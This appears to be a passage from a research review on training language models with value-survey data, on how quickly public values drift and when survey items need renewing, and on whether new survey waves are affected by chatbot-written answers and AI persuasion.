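The studies also tested different things. Skobelev and colleagues checked their results on respondents whose answers they had not used in training, and found median ratios of 1.03 to 1.08. This shows that a model can learn how a group answers a question. Ziaei tested whether a model could apply that knowledge to new questions.

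### Training for one culture at a time

If survey training taught a model a culture's values, the benefit should appear in tasks other than surveys. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter for each of ten cultures on World Values Survey data. They then used every adapter to classify texts from each culture as offensive or not, with 68,607 texts in all. If the training worked, the Korean adapter, for example, should be the most accurate on Korean texts.

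To measure this, they introduced a cultural distinctiveness score:

D = (1/n) Σ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

Mⱼᵢ is the F1 score of culture j's adapter on culture i's texts, and n is the number of cultures. If the Korean adapter scores 0.30 on Korean texts and the best adapter for those texts scores 0.40, Korea contributes 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The result is 1 if every culture's own adapter does best on that culture's texts. The result was 0.76 for Llama, 0.81 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen.

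These numbers are hard to interpret because ten identical adapters would also score exactly 1. Qwen's 0.92 could mean that its adapters learned distinct cultures or that they barely differ. Llama's full grid of results is more informative and shows no clear tendency for adapters to do best on their own culture.

Adding short scenarios about local norms to the survey data raised all three scores, to 0.89, 0.83 and 0.94. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that surveys lack the context a model needs to apply a value. But Llama was the only model that clearly improved at the offensiveness judgments themselves.

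Survey training raised the base Llama model's average F1 score on offensiveness judgments from 23.8% to 27.2% but lowered the post-trained version's score from 30.0% to 28.0%. The base model also gave fewer invalid replies after training, so part of its gain may come from following the required format more often.

The same is true of a test of factual knowledge in subjects such as biology and mathematics. The base model scored 35% before training, 49% with the Bengali adapter and 20% with the Turkish one. It is very unlikely to have learned biology from Bangladeshi survey answers. Averaged over the ten adapters, factual scores fell slightly for both versions of Llama.

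Czolgowski and Iyasele tried a narrower intervention. They compared models' answers with those of 63 demographic groups in China, Slovakia and the United States on one question, which asked how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of two models, they picked the five groups it matched worst and trained it on those groups' most common answers to non-religious questions.

For Bielik, a Polish model, the five groups were all American, and its average distance from them fell by 16.8%. Czolgowski and Iyasele take this as evidence that the model learned transferable cultural patterns. But its distance from Chinese groups grew by 50.2% on average, and the five worst-matched groups were now all elderly and Chinese.

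More likely, the model learned to choose higher numbers. Before training, it had answered 5 about 90% of the time for one group of American men, 37% of whom chose 10. Higher answers brought it closer to Americans and to Slovaks, who are moderately religious, and further from the Chinese, 52% of whom chose 1. The average over all untargeted groups did not change significantly because the gains and losses partly cancelled out.

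With Qwen3-4B, the method failed even for its targets. All five groups were Chinese, and the model moved further from four of them.

### Which of these failures are Goodhart effects

In Ziaei's results, training for the right answers went with a loss of spread, which looks like a Goodhart effect. But even among the models without survey training, higher accuracy was not a sign of more spread. GPT-4o was the most accurate of them, at 52.8%, and had a dispersion retention of 0.58, while the two least accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 9B, had 0.87 and 0.73. Accuracy was already a poor measure of how well a model represents disagreement, and this became a problem when models were trained for it. The distribution-shaped reward was a poor measure too, because a model could get the highest reward only by giving everyone the same answer.

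GPT-2 became less accurate about English speakers' norms as a side effect of training on something else. Bielik's failure is closer to overfitting, but to groups rather than questions. Results improved for six of the 12 remaining American groups and got worse for the other six, so the benefit did not reliably extend even to other Americans.

The best candidate for a true Goodhart effect is a less conspicuous result from Jo. After training had moved the model's multiple-choice answers toward those of Americans, Jo asked it for free-text answers on topics including the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 replies to each question. The replies were not discernibly different from the original model's. This fits the causal variant of Goodhart's effect. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that intervening on a proxy may not affect the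 goal when the link between them is not causal.

After training, the model's multiple-choice answers were a less reliable guide to its other statements. The evidence is limited, since it comes from one very small model and an informal reading of the replies, and the link between multiple-choice and free-text answers is weak in untrained models too.

### Safeguards

Researchers can test a trained model on respondents, questions or whole topics held back from training, and each choice measures something different. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) separates two uses of a trained model. One is to improve an estimate for a question that some people have already answered, and testing on new respondents is fair for this use. The other is to predict answers to new questions or from new kinds of people, so the test has to include such questions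 or people.

Held-out questions can still leak into the prompt. Two of Ziaei's six test questions, on women as political leaders and on homosexuality, contribute to an index that was summarized in the descriptions of respondents, so the model received a hint about the answers. The overall pattern was the same without these two questions, but only four remained. Czolgowski and Iyasele avoided the problem more thoroughly by removing every religious question from the training data.

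Accuracy should be reported with a measure of the spread of answers in each country, and compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Measuring spread is not enough on its own, because random answers can also produce spread. Ziaei's mixture of two models kept more of the spread partly by giving some people answers that had little to do with them. The self-correlation distance could detect this, since random answers weaken the correlations between questions.

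Behavioural checks matter most when the aim is to change a model's own values. A developer should compare the advice a model gives before and after training, because the values a model states can differ from the choices it makes. The developer should also check the model's general abilities. Jo's model got worse at a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge after the Pew training, perhaps because it had learned to spread its answers across the options even when only one was correct.

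The last safeguard is to keep the survey used for evaluation out of training entirely. Deleting the exact questions is not enough. The European Values Study and the World Values Survey share many items, so a developer who trains on one has partly trained on the other. Jo's results across topics suggest that training on even unrelated Pew questions would shift the model's answers. If a model was trained on any opinion survey, the closeness of its answers to a similar survey can still show how well it predicts people, but is no longer independent evidence about its own values. Outsiders can take this into account only if developers disclose which surveys they used.

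## How fast human values change and how long survey data stay usable

Even a survey that no developer has trained on becomes less accurate with age, because the people it describes change their answers. The size of this change, called drift, depends on the question. Some answers have moved by more than 40 points within a generation and others by about one.

### Fast and slow questions

Gallup has polled Americans since 1996 on whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages. Support rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, or about 1.7 points a year (Gallup, 2026). It was still 71% in 2023, then fell to 69%, 68% and, in May 2026, 65%. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 6-point drop from 2023 to 2026 is only just larger than chance would normally produce, but three falls in a row make a real decline more likely.

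Most of the decline was among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37%, while Democrats' stayed at 87%, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). When the parties shift in opposite directions, the changes can cancel out in a national figure. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* describes national support as steady between 2021 and 2025, although Republicans had become less supportive and Democrats more so.

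Other answers have barely changed. In Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, 7% of Americans found extramarital affairs morally acceptable in 2001 and 8% did in 2025, and the figures for cloning humans are the same. Acceptance of gambling was 63% in both years but reached 71% in between, so equal results in two years do not prove that opinion was stable between them.

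Moral opinions that have changed slowly for years can also shift quickly. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours it tracks fell by 6 to 9 points in the year to May 2026. Acceptance of three of the five, birth control, gambling and cloning animals, had been fairly steady for most of the time Gallup has tracked it. Gallup calls all five falls significant, but the margin of error for each item is about 5 points, so part of the movement may be noise.

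Japan has some of the longest survey series outside the West. The Institute of Statistical Mathematics has asked largely the same questions every five years since 1953 in its *Surveys on the Japanese National Character*. One question is whether people would rather be a man or a woman if they could be born again. *Public Opinion in Japan* (2016) reports that 27% of women chose to be a woman in 1958 and 59% in 1988, a rise of about 1.1 points a year.

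The broadcaster NHK has run a separate Japanese survey since 1973. Views on family and gender have changed most. *How the Japanese Have Changed over 45 Years [Part II]* (Aramaki, Murata and Yoshizawa, 2019) also describes a long decline in the belief that voting and demonstrations have any influence. But answers about using honorific language toward elders and being glad to have been born in Japan hardly changed in 45 years.

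### Changed minds and new generations

A population's answers can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. A survey that questions a new sample each time measures only the combined effect. A rough calculation shows how much replacement could contribute:

yearly drift from replacement ≈ r × (y − o)

Here r is the share of adults replaced each year, y is the percentage of new adults who hold the view, and o is the percentage among those who die. Suppose r is 1.5%. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 78% of people aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 or over. If these age groups stand in for new adults and those who die, replacement adds about 0.4 points a year to support.

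Even if every new adult had supported same-sex marriage and nobody who died had, generational replacement would have raised support by only 1.5 points a year, less than the actual 1.7. Many adults must therefore have changed their minds. Replacement also cannot explain the recent decline in support, because it still raises support.

Panels separate the two routes more directly by questioning the same people repeatedly. However, a changed answer does not always mean a changed mind, since people misread questions, guess or react to the week's news. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, distinguish two models of how a person answers:

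active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + νₜ

settled dispositions: yₜ = U + νₜ

In both models, yₜ is the person's answer in round t and νₜ is whatever influences that answer at that moment. Under active updating, each influence carries over into later answers. Under settled dispositions, the person has a lasting tendency U, formed before the study, and returns to it after every deviation.

Three rounds are enough to compare the models. If people update, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they are settled, the first two should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey estimate

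expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

where α is a constant, β measures how predictable the third answer is at all, and φ is the relative weight of the second answer. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 indicate updating.

Kiley and Vaisey use the example of a survey question about whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 Americans, 257 changed their answer between the first two rounds. If all 257 had stable opinions and had given one untypical answer, about half (129) should have repeated their second answer in the third round. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

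That count is probably too low, because some people who had really changed their minds are among the expected 129. If c people changed for good and the rest were equally likely to keep their new answer or go back to their old one, then c + (257 − c)/2 = 147, which gives c = 37, still only 1.6% of the sample. But if all 37 had moved in the same direction over the two years between rounds, they would have shifted the national figure by 0.8 points a year. At that rate, the survey figure would be off by 5 points after about six years.

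### How settled adults are

Kiley and Vaisey applied their test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey's panels, in which the survey interviewed the same people three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating on about 40% of the questions and little on most of the others, with φ below 0.6.

Gay rights were an exception. All six questions on the subject showed updating, which fits the replacement arithmetic. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted considerably in those years, but individuals showed little lasting change, so new generations probably account for most of the shift. Where updating differed by age, it was usually more common among younger adults.

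People updated their answers to some questions because the subject had changed. Answers about confidence in the executive branch, for example, go out of date when a new president takes office. That question had the highest φ of all, and the evidence came mainly from the 2008–2012 panel, during which the presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, returned to the same questions with a method that tries to reproduce all three rounds of answers instead of predicting only the last. Analysing each panel separately gave 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them, the updating model fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Among the questions asked in all three panels, the settled model fitted better every time for 69 and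 the updating model for only three. Those three concerned reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars, which are habits or possessions, not opinions.

The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun normally stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that their method cannot measure what share of people changed. Four years may also be too short to detect the effects of marriage, parenthood or a new job.

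Philipp Lersch's objection in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) centers on duration. He used panels lasting up to 36 years and a model that let each person's answers trend up or down at their own rate. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that this model fitted best for 297 of his 428 questions, the settled model for 112, and the original updating model for none. Lersch concluded that experiences in adulthood can permanently change people's values. But the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that would be 3.5 percentage points if everyone moved the same way.

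Edelmann and colleagues argue that the two sides disagreed largely because they asked whether people change at all, to which the answer is almost always yes. They instead measured how much of the lasting variation in answers comes from change during the panel:

ω = V(C) / (V(C) + V(D))

V(C) is the variation due to lasting change within people, and V(D) is the variation due to stable differences between people. Across 609 questions from Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, the median ω was 0.094 and the highest was 0.26. Most of the lasting variation therefore comes from differences that existed before the panel began. Questions on gender roles, civil liberties and religious identity had especially low ω.

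Old survey results can be out of date even when ω is low. Suppose support for something rises steadily from 50% to 60% during a panel because everyone becomes slightly more favourable. This common shift would account for well under 1% of the lasting variation, since people on opposite sides remain far apart. Yet a survey from the first year would be 10 points too low by the last. Panels show how opinions change, but researchers need repeated national figures to tell whether a survey is out of date.

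The panel findings are more useful for predicting where the influence of chatbots would appear. If most views form before adulthood, chatbots may have a more lasting effect on teenagers than on their parents. This effect would appear slowly in surveys of adults because, at a replacement rate of 1.5% a year, people who reached adulthood after a given date make up only about 15% of adults ten years later.

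### Countries moving apart

Drift also differs between countries. In World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, national averages moved apart on 27 of 40 questions about values. The spread between countries grew by 141% for the justifiability of homosexuality, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of teaching children obedience. Most of this divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world on tolerance and personal freedom, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

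An average across countries can stay almost the same while values within each country change a lot. Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The unweighted average of the two countries fell by only 2 points, from 35.5% to 33.5%.

The set of countries changed from wave to wave, which could create a false trend, but the divergence also appears among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Most of the divergence in that group happened between the 1990s and 2000s, with no significant further change in the 2010s, so it would be a mistake to project it forward at the earlier pace.

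As countries' values diverge, the gap between a model and Pakistani opinion can grow even if the model's answers stay the same. This divergence also complicates the finding that models resemble recent survey waves more than old ones, because a recent wave has no single world opinion for a model to resemble.

### A rule for renewing an item

The simplest rule for renewing survey data compares expected drift with the error that researchers are willing to accept. If an answer moves by d points a year and the data are a years old, the expected error is |d| × a. The item is due for renewal when

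|d| × a > T

where T is the tolerated error. The data last for T / |d| years. With a tolerance of 5 points, an item that moves 1 point a year lasts 5 years, and one that moves 0.2 points lasts 25.

Sampling error is a rough guide to how much drift to tolerate. For 1,200 respondents, the margin of error is about 2.8 points. If the tolerance were much smaller, researchers would often have to replace a survey because of differences that a new one of the same size could not detect. Drift of 1 point a year exceeds this margin after 2.8 years, and drift of 0.2 points a year exceeds it after 14.

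The original figure may already be wrong by up to the sampling margin of 2.8 points, and drift can add to this error. A cautious researcher who wants to keep the total error within 5 points can therefore allow only 2.2 points of drift, which shortens the two lifetimes from 5 and 25 years to about 2 and 11.

The table applies the simple rule to the American and Japanese series, with a tolerance of 5 points.

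| Answer | Period | Change | Points per year | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: same-sex marriages should be valid | 1996–2022 | 27% to 71% | 1.7 | 3 years |
| The same answer | 2023–2026 | 71% to 65% | −2.0 | 2.5 years |
| Japan: women who would choose to be reborn as women | 1958–1988 | 27% to 59% | 1.1 | 5 years |
| US: polygamy is acceptable | 2001–2025 | 7% to 21% | 0.6 | 9 years |
| US: the death penalty is acceptable | 2001–2025 | 63% to 56% | −0.3 | 17 years |
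| US: extramarital affairs are acceptable | 2001–2025 | 7% to 8% | 0.04 | 120 years |

Nobody should wait 120 years to ask about affairs again. The figure means only that past drift gives no reason to hurry.

The rule also works in reverse, since dividing the tolerance by the age of the data gives the rate of drift above which an item is due. These are the ages of some wave 7 answers and of the Moral Machine choices in December 2026.

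| Record | Collected | Age | Due if drift exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 7, Bolivia (earliest) | From January 2017 | 9.9 years | 0.5 points a year |
| Wave 7, United States | Spring 2017 | 9.6 years | 0.5 |
| Wave 7, Canada | October 2020 | 6.1 years | 0.8 |
| Wave 7, Britain | Until September 2022 | 4.2 years | 1.2 |
| Wave 7, India | June and July 2023 | 3.4 years | 1.5 |
| Moral Machine | June 2016 to October 2018 at the latest | 8.1–10.5 years | 0.5–0.6 |

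By this standard, American wave 7 answers are long overdue for replacement on subjects where opinion moves as fast as it did on same-sex marriage, but are still usable on subjects like the death penalty. The Moral Machine's published averages don't show change over time, so researchers cannot tell whether they need replacing. A shift of 5 percentage points in people's choices would change one of its effects by 0.1.

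The World Values Survey lists its eighth wave as 2024 to 2026. Its waves have started about six years apart on average. In a country that takes part in every wave, responses to an item can therefore shift by about 0.8 points a year without exceeding the tolerance between waves.

### Where the rule can fail

The rule needs an estimate of yearly drift, and two surveys give only an imprecise one. With 1,200 people in each, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. If the surveys are ten years apart, the yearly drift is uncertain by about 0.4 points. An item that seems to move 0.2 points a year could be moving 0.6, and its data would then stay usable for 8 years instead of 25. A longer series with more surveys reduces this uncertainty.

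To compare answers over time, the question also has to be asked in the same setting each time. In May 2004, 42% of Americans told Gallup that same-sex marriages should be valid, after answering other questions about gay rights. In four polls that year without those earlier questions, the figure was between 32% and 36%. If opinion moves 1.7 points a year, that gap of 6 to 10 points could be mistaken for four to six years of change. Switching from interviews to web questionnaires can also make opinion appear to change when it hasn't.

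Even a well-measured rate may become outdated. Support for same-sex marriage was 64% in May 2017, shortly after the American wave 7 interviews, and 65% in May 2026. The 2017 figure is therefore only 1 point below the latest one, but it was 7 points too low in 2022 and 2023. Because of the party split, 2017 data could also still be accurate for the country as a whole but not for Republicans.

Sudden events can change answers even to survey items that usually change slowly. In Japan, support for emancipative and secular values fell substantially in the first months of the pandemic and was still lower a year later. A researcher who projected from earlier rates of change would have missed this. Researchers can therefore check items with a long calculated lifetime less often, but they should still check them.

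### Why a whole survey has no single renewal date

Suppose half the items in a survey move 1 point a year and half move 0.2. The average drift is 0.6 points a year, so under a rule that allows 5 points of average drift, the whole survey would be renewed after 8.3 years. By then the fast items would be off by 8.3 points and the slow ones by 1.7. Renewing everything after five years would keep the fast items within 5 points, but it would also repeat many questions whose answers had hardly changed. It makes more sense to set a separate renewal date for each item in each country, with earlier checks for groups that are moving in opposite directions.

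Researchers also learn little about an average over the whole questionnaire from the date of its oldest fast-moving items. If a model's average distance from a country grows by 2 points, the cause could be a 20-point change on a tenth of the questions. Researchers should look at those items before concluding that the model's values have shifted.

Renewing survey data on a schedule cannot fill in subjects that earlier questionnaires left out. In 2021, Gallup first asked whether changing one's gender is morally acceptable, and 46% of Americans said it was. Gallup did not ask again until 2023, so the series has only one reading from before ChatGPT. Acceptance has since fallen to 38%, but we can't tell from this series whether it was already falling before ChatGPT.

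Survey questions about whether a chatbot should comfort a grieving child or refuse a user's request have an even shorter history. Related questions about human carers or advisers are an imperfect substitute because people may want a machine to behave differently. Researchers need new questions for these subjects, and they can measure change only from the first survey onward.

### Whether the yardstick should stay fixed

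Comparing a model with a fixed survey can reveal changes that comparing it with the latest survey would hide. Suppose a model supports same-sex marriage in 71% of repeated trials in 2022, and a later version does so in 65% in 2026. Both figures match that year's Gallup poll, so the model appears unchanged relative to current opinion, even though its support has fallen 6 points relative to the 2022 poll. If people and models influence each other, the values of both could change a lot without any gap appearing between them.

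Old survey data preserve the moral errors of their time. Kiley and Vaisey note that more than 40% of American adults in 1972 supported a law against interracial marriage. A model trained to match that year's responses would favour such a law in about four of every ten trials. There is no reason to think that people in 2022 were the first to be free of comparable errors.

Using the record only to detect change avoids building those errors into a model. But an auditor who must explain every departure from the 2022 answers will still put as much effort into explaining moral improvements as corruption. Auditors can use the record to ask why a model changed, but they should not presume that the change was for the worse.

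Updating the reference point with new surveys has the opposite weakness, because it then shifts whether people have learned something or been manipulated. The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage shows how hard the two can be to tell apart. Gallup points out that the fall coincided with conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. People will disagree about whether voters reconsidered after hearing new arguments or were swayed by propaganda. A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show whether they had changed their minds and whether the change lasted, but not whether they had good reasons.

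In *ProgressGym* (2024), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed a third option, which is for AI systems to learn how human morality develops so that they do not lock in the errors of the present. Its tests are built from nine centuries of historical text and 18 language models trained to represent different periods. One test requires a system to follow changing values, another to predict the next changes, and a third to manage the influence that people and the system have on each other.

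Past change is not a reliable guide to future values, because a trend can reverse. Extending the rise in support for same-sex marriage at 1.7 points a year would have given about 78% in 2026, 13 points above the actual figure. Even a correct forecast would not settle whether a change is good, since a system could accurately predict that a society will become crueller.

Qiu's later paper, *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, gives a reason to keep some evidence fixed. It describes how evidence can be counted twice as it passes between people and an AI. This double counting cannot affect answers collected before 2022. But those answers also leave out anything people have learned since, so they should not outweigh all newer evidence.

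Each renewal should therefore add a dated reading and keep the earlier ones. It should also retain questions on which nearly everyone agrees. The General Social Survey dropped its question about laws against interracial marriage when support for them had become rare, so its later rounds could not show whether that support was returning. Gallup's question on birth control might have seemed unnecessary in 2025, when 90% of Americans found it morally acceptable, but a year later the figure was 83%, the lowest since Gallup first asked.

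## Surveys taken since chatbots spread, and how to renew the yardstick

Two of the main value surveys are collecting answers again, in waves that began after ChatGPT's release. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024, and the European Values Study began its sixth in December 2025. These waves will show how answers have changed, but a new answer may differ from an old one because a chatbot wrote it or changed the respondent's mind.

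### The new waves

Canada and Thailand were the first countries in the eighth wave. In a call for more national teams, the World Values Survey (2025) set a target of over 80 countries, about the same as the one wave 7 missed. Each team has to raise its own money, so countries join at different times. The official dates are 2024 to 2026, but Alexander (2022) expects the wave to finish by the end of 2028. *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, the source of that estimate, is a grant record that now includes a final report on the South African survey.

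The organisers of the eighth World Values Survey planned to repeat about 150 earlier questions, some 60% of the questionnaire, according to IPSA's *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*. Only those questions will have answers from before chatbots spread to compare with the new ones. The deadline for proposing new topics was 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, and the priority themes included misinformation and social media but not AI.

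In Europe, most of the new answers will come from the European Values Study. Under an agreement with the World Values Survey, it will run the European fieldwork with its own questionnaire, and the two organisations will publish a joint data file covering the questions they share (European Values Study, 2023). The study's *Survey 2026* explains that the questionnaire keeps the long-running questions but adds a framework based on the European Union's stated values, such as non-discrimination and the rule of law.

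The World Values Survey had announced no release of wave 8 data by June 2026, and the European Values Study had announced none from its new wave by mid-November. The European Values Study began fieldwork for its previous wave in September 2017, released the first partial data after 15 months and released the full data after 37. At that pace, it would release the first data from the new wave in March 2027 and the full data in January 2029, though the pandemic slowed the previous wave.

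A few countries already have their own results. In South Africa, interviewers questioned 4,000 people face to face, in seven languages, between October and December 2024. Because South Africa was missing from wave 7, its last answers from before chatbots come from an earlier wave, and much of any change since then may have happened before chatbots spread. Britain is running both surveys in 2026, and about 5,500 people will answer the questions they share. Results are due early in 2027, according to King's College London's *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026).

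In Greece, the research organisation diaNEOsis surveyed 1,200 people in March and April 2025. Its *World Values Survey Wave 8* (2025) reports that 69% called religion important in their lives, down from 82% in 2017. Its *World Values Survey* (2026) reports that support for a strong leader not controlled by parliament or elections rose by 8.7 percentage points to 17.7%. Attributing either change to chatbots would be rash. Some of the Greek respondents answered through a web panel, and a move to the web exaggerated the decline of religion in the American General Social Survey.

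### Whether people wrote the answers

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers online questionnaires as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers include to catch careless people and simple bots. Its answers were also coherent. For example, invented people with higher incomes reported paying more rent, and older ones were more likely to report owning a home. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

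One of the agent's failures is especially relevant to value surveys. On a scale that measures people's appetite for chaos, it never endorsed two of the items, which Westwood attributes to the model's safety training. Answers written by AI would therefore not be random noise, because they would pull the results toward the model's own values. Suppose a model writes a share c of the answers and agrees with a statement m percent of the time, while people agree h percent of the time. The survey then shows

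observed = (1 − c)h + cm

and the gap between the model and the survey is only (1 − c) times the true gap between the model and people. If people agree 40% of the time and the model 80%, the true gap is 40 points. It would appear as 39.6 points if the model wrote 1% of the answers, and as 33.6 if it wrote 16%. The model would look more human because some of the "human" answers were its own.

An agent's ability to do this does not show that many agents do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that the debate lumps together people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that run their own accounts on a survey platform. In their view, Westwood demonstrated only that an agent can complete a survey. To do so repeatedly, it would also need a believable account history on platforms that track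 their members' behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise the company.

Respondents to some surveys commonly get help from chatbots. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. This is a smaller problem for the World Values Survey, which generally has no open-ended questions, because a chatbot saves little effort when the answer is a single click.

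The best figures on how often AI completes whole questionnaires come from a 2026 study led by Prolific's Andrew Gordon, who also replied to Westwood. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses collected by 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Gordon suspects that even these flagged responses came from the crude scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades, rather than from chatbots. The responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that the researchers tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

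In an earlier trial, Gordon's detection tool correctly identified all 125 AI-completed surveys and wrongly flagged none of the 124 human ones. With so few surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2.4%. All the flags at the 12 companies could therefore be false alarms, but most of those at Mechanical Turk could not. A more serious limitation is that the trial used four commercial AI products and one agent built by Prolific, so it is weak evidence about agents that others have designed to avoid detection. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, who may be more honest than average. Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine the tool, though Westwood also relies on software that Gordon cannot check.

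AI-completed questionnaires still seem rare on most platforms, though Gordon would not confidently predict even the next couple of months. The result for Mechanical Turk is a problem for anyone who wants to repeat the older collections of moral judgments, because its workers contributed to Scruples and Social Chemistry 101. A new round on the same platform might differ from the old one because of bots.

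Probability samples are less exposed to AI-generated answers than opt-in panels because nobody can volunteer for them. On an opt-in panel, someone with an AI agent and several accounts could be paid many times. When researchers draw addresses at random and mail one invitation to each, a dishonest recipient can fake only one questionnaire. The recipient could still have an agent fill it in, which is much harder with an interviewer in the room. But an interviewer who invents face-to-face interviews could now use a chatbot to produce more varied answers than people tend to make up.

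Home interviews are still the World Values Survey's main method, according to WVS Indonesia, but the organisers expected some wave 8 teams to have respondents fill in the questionnaire themselves. The Greek team recruited part of its sample through Cint, a commercial marketplace for survey respondents. It checked all of the interviews electronically and 30% of them by calling people back. Researchers who want to know whether wave 8 answers are human will have to check each country's method.

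### Whether the opinions are independent of AI

A person can also sincerely give an opinion that came from a chatbot. Experiments leave little doubt that AI can change minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The AI also raised more money for a charity. The people it talked to rated it above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers had listed in advance, including explaining what a donation would achieve.

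*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

In these experiments, the AI was trying to persuade people. In ordinary use, people mostly ask a chatbot for help with something else, and it may influence their opinions only in passing, so a typical conversation probably has a smaller effect.

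The AI's total effect in the comparison with canvassers, 12.8 points, is therefore not an estimate of how far chatbots have moved a country. A rough calculation shows what else one would need to know:

national shift ≈ share of people reached × net direction × effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose that in one year a fifth of adults have an openly persuasive conversation about some policy, that these conversations shift their views by an average of 12.8 points, and that a quarter of the shift lasts. If 60% of the conversations favour the policy and 40% oppose it, the effects mostly cancel and the national average moves by about 0.1 points. If all of them favour it, the average moves by about 0.6 points. Only the 12.8 comes from an experiment, and the other inputs are invented.

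The direction in which chatbots push people's views therefore matters as much as how persuasive they are. Rival campaign advertisements partly cancel out, but chatbots may not, because models from different developers lean the same way on many questions. For example, most of those tested against the World Values Survey lean toward self-expression values. Small pushes in the same direction on hundreds of millions of people could change a national average more than large pushes in opposite directions.

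These experiments also do not show what years of use would do, since small effects could add up, level off or fade. An auditor who compared only averages would miss any change in opinion that did not move the average. For example, if every chatbot argued against its user's views, supporters and opponents would move toward each other, and the average could stay the same while the spread of opinion shrank.

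People may also be easier to influence on policies and donations than on the subjects of a value survey, such as the importance of God or obedience in children. Panel studies suggest that most adults' answers on such subjects are fairly settled, so an experiment on policies or donations is weak evidence about how easily those answers could be changed.

### Keeping the old answers beside each new wave

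The simplest way to update the reference point is to keep the pre-2022 answers unchanged and report each new survey wave next to them. Auditors can then tell whether a model's answers have shifted on their own or along with the public's. They cannot tell from this comparison whether the models influenced the public, the public influenced the models, or both responded to the same events.

New survey waves are expensive, though keeping old files costs almost nothing. King's College London's *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* puts the grant for the British round of the World Values Survey at £1 million. If that survey supplies half of the 5,500 British respondents, the grant comes to about £360 each, though it presumably pays for more than interviews. The South African survey had a grant of 2.88 million Swedish kronor, or 720 kronor per respondent. These costs are another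 reason to renew questions separately.

The frozen answers also don't cover the 100 to 120 questions that the organisers planned to add in wave 8. The first answers to those questions come from people who already had access to chatbots.

### Overlapping methods and questionnaires

A bridge survey, such as the European Social Survey's current round, keeps a change of method from being mistaken for a change in values. The European Values Study and the World Values Survey plan a different kind of overlap. Where national teams can manage it, half of the sample will get one organisation's questionnaire and half the other's, with at least 1,200 people in each half. Everyone answers the shared questions in the same period, so a difference between the halves would show that the surrounding questions influence the answers. The comparison would measure the effect of switching from interviews to the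 web only if the halves also used different methods.

An overlap roughly doubles the fieldwork and still gives an imprecise estimate. The margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points with 1,200 people in each half, and about 2.6 with 2,750, as Britain may have.

Overlaps that begin now are also harder to interpret, because some web respondents may use AI to write their answers. Suppose 46% of web respondents approve of something, compared with 40% of those who talked to an interviewer. Before 2022, researchers could attribute the 6-point difference to the method, apart from sampling error. Today, AI-written answers could account for part of it. If researchers use the full 6 points to adjust answers from 2018, they may be correcting for AI use that didn't affect those answers. Face-to-face interviews are therefore worth keeping for at least part of each sample, even where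 the web has become the main method.

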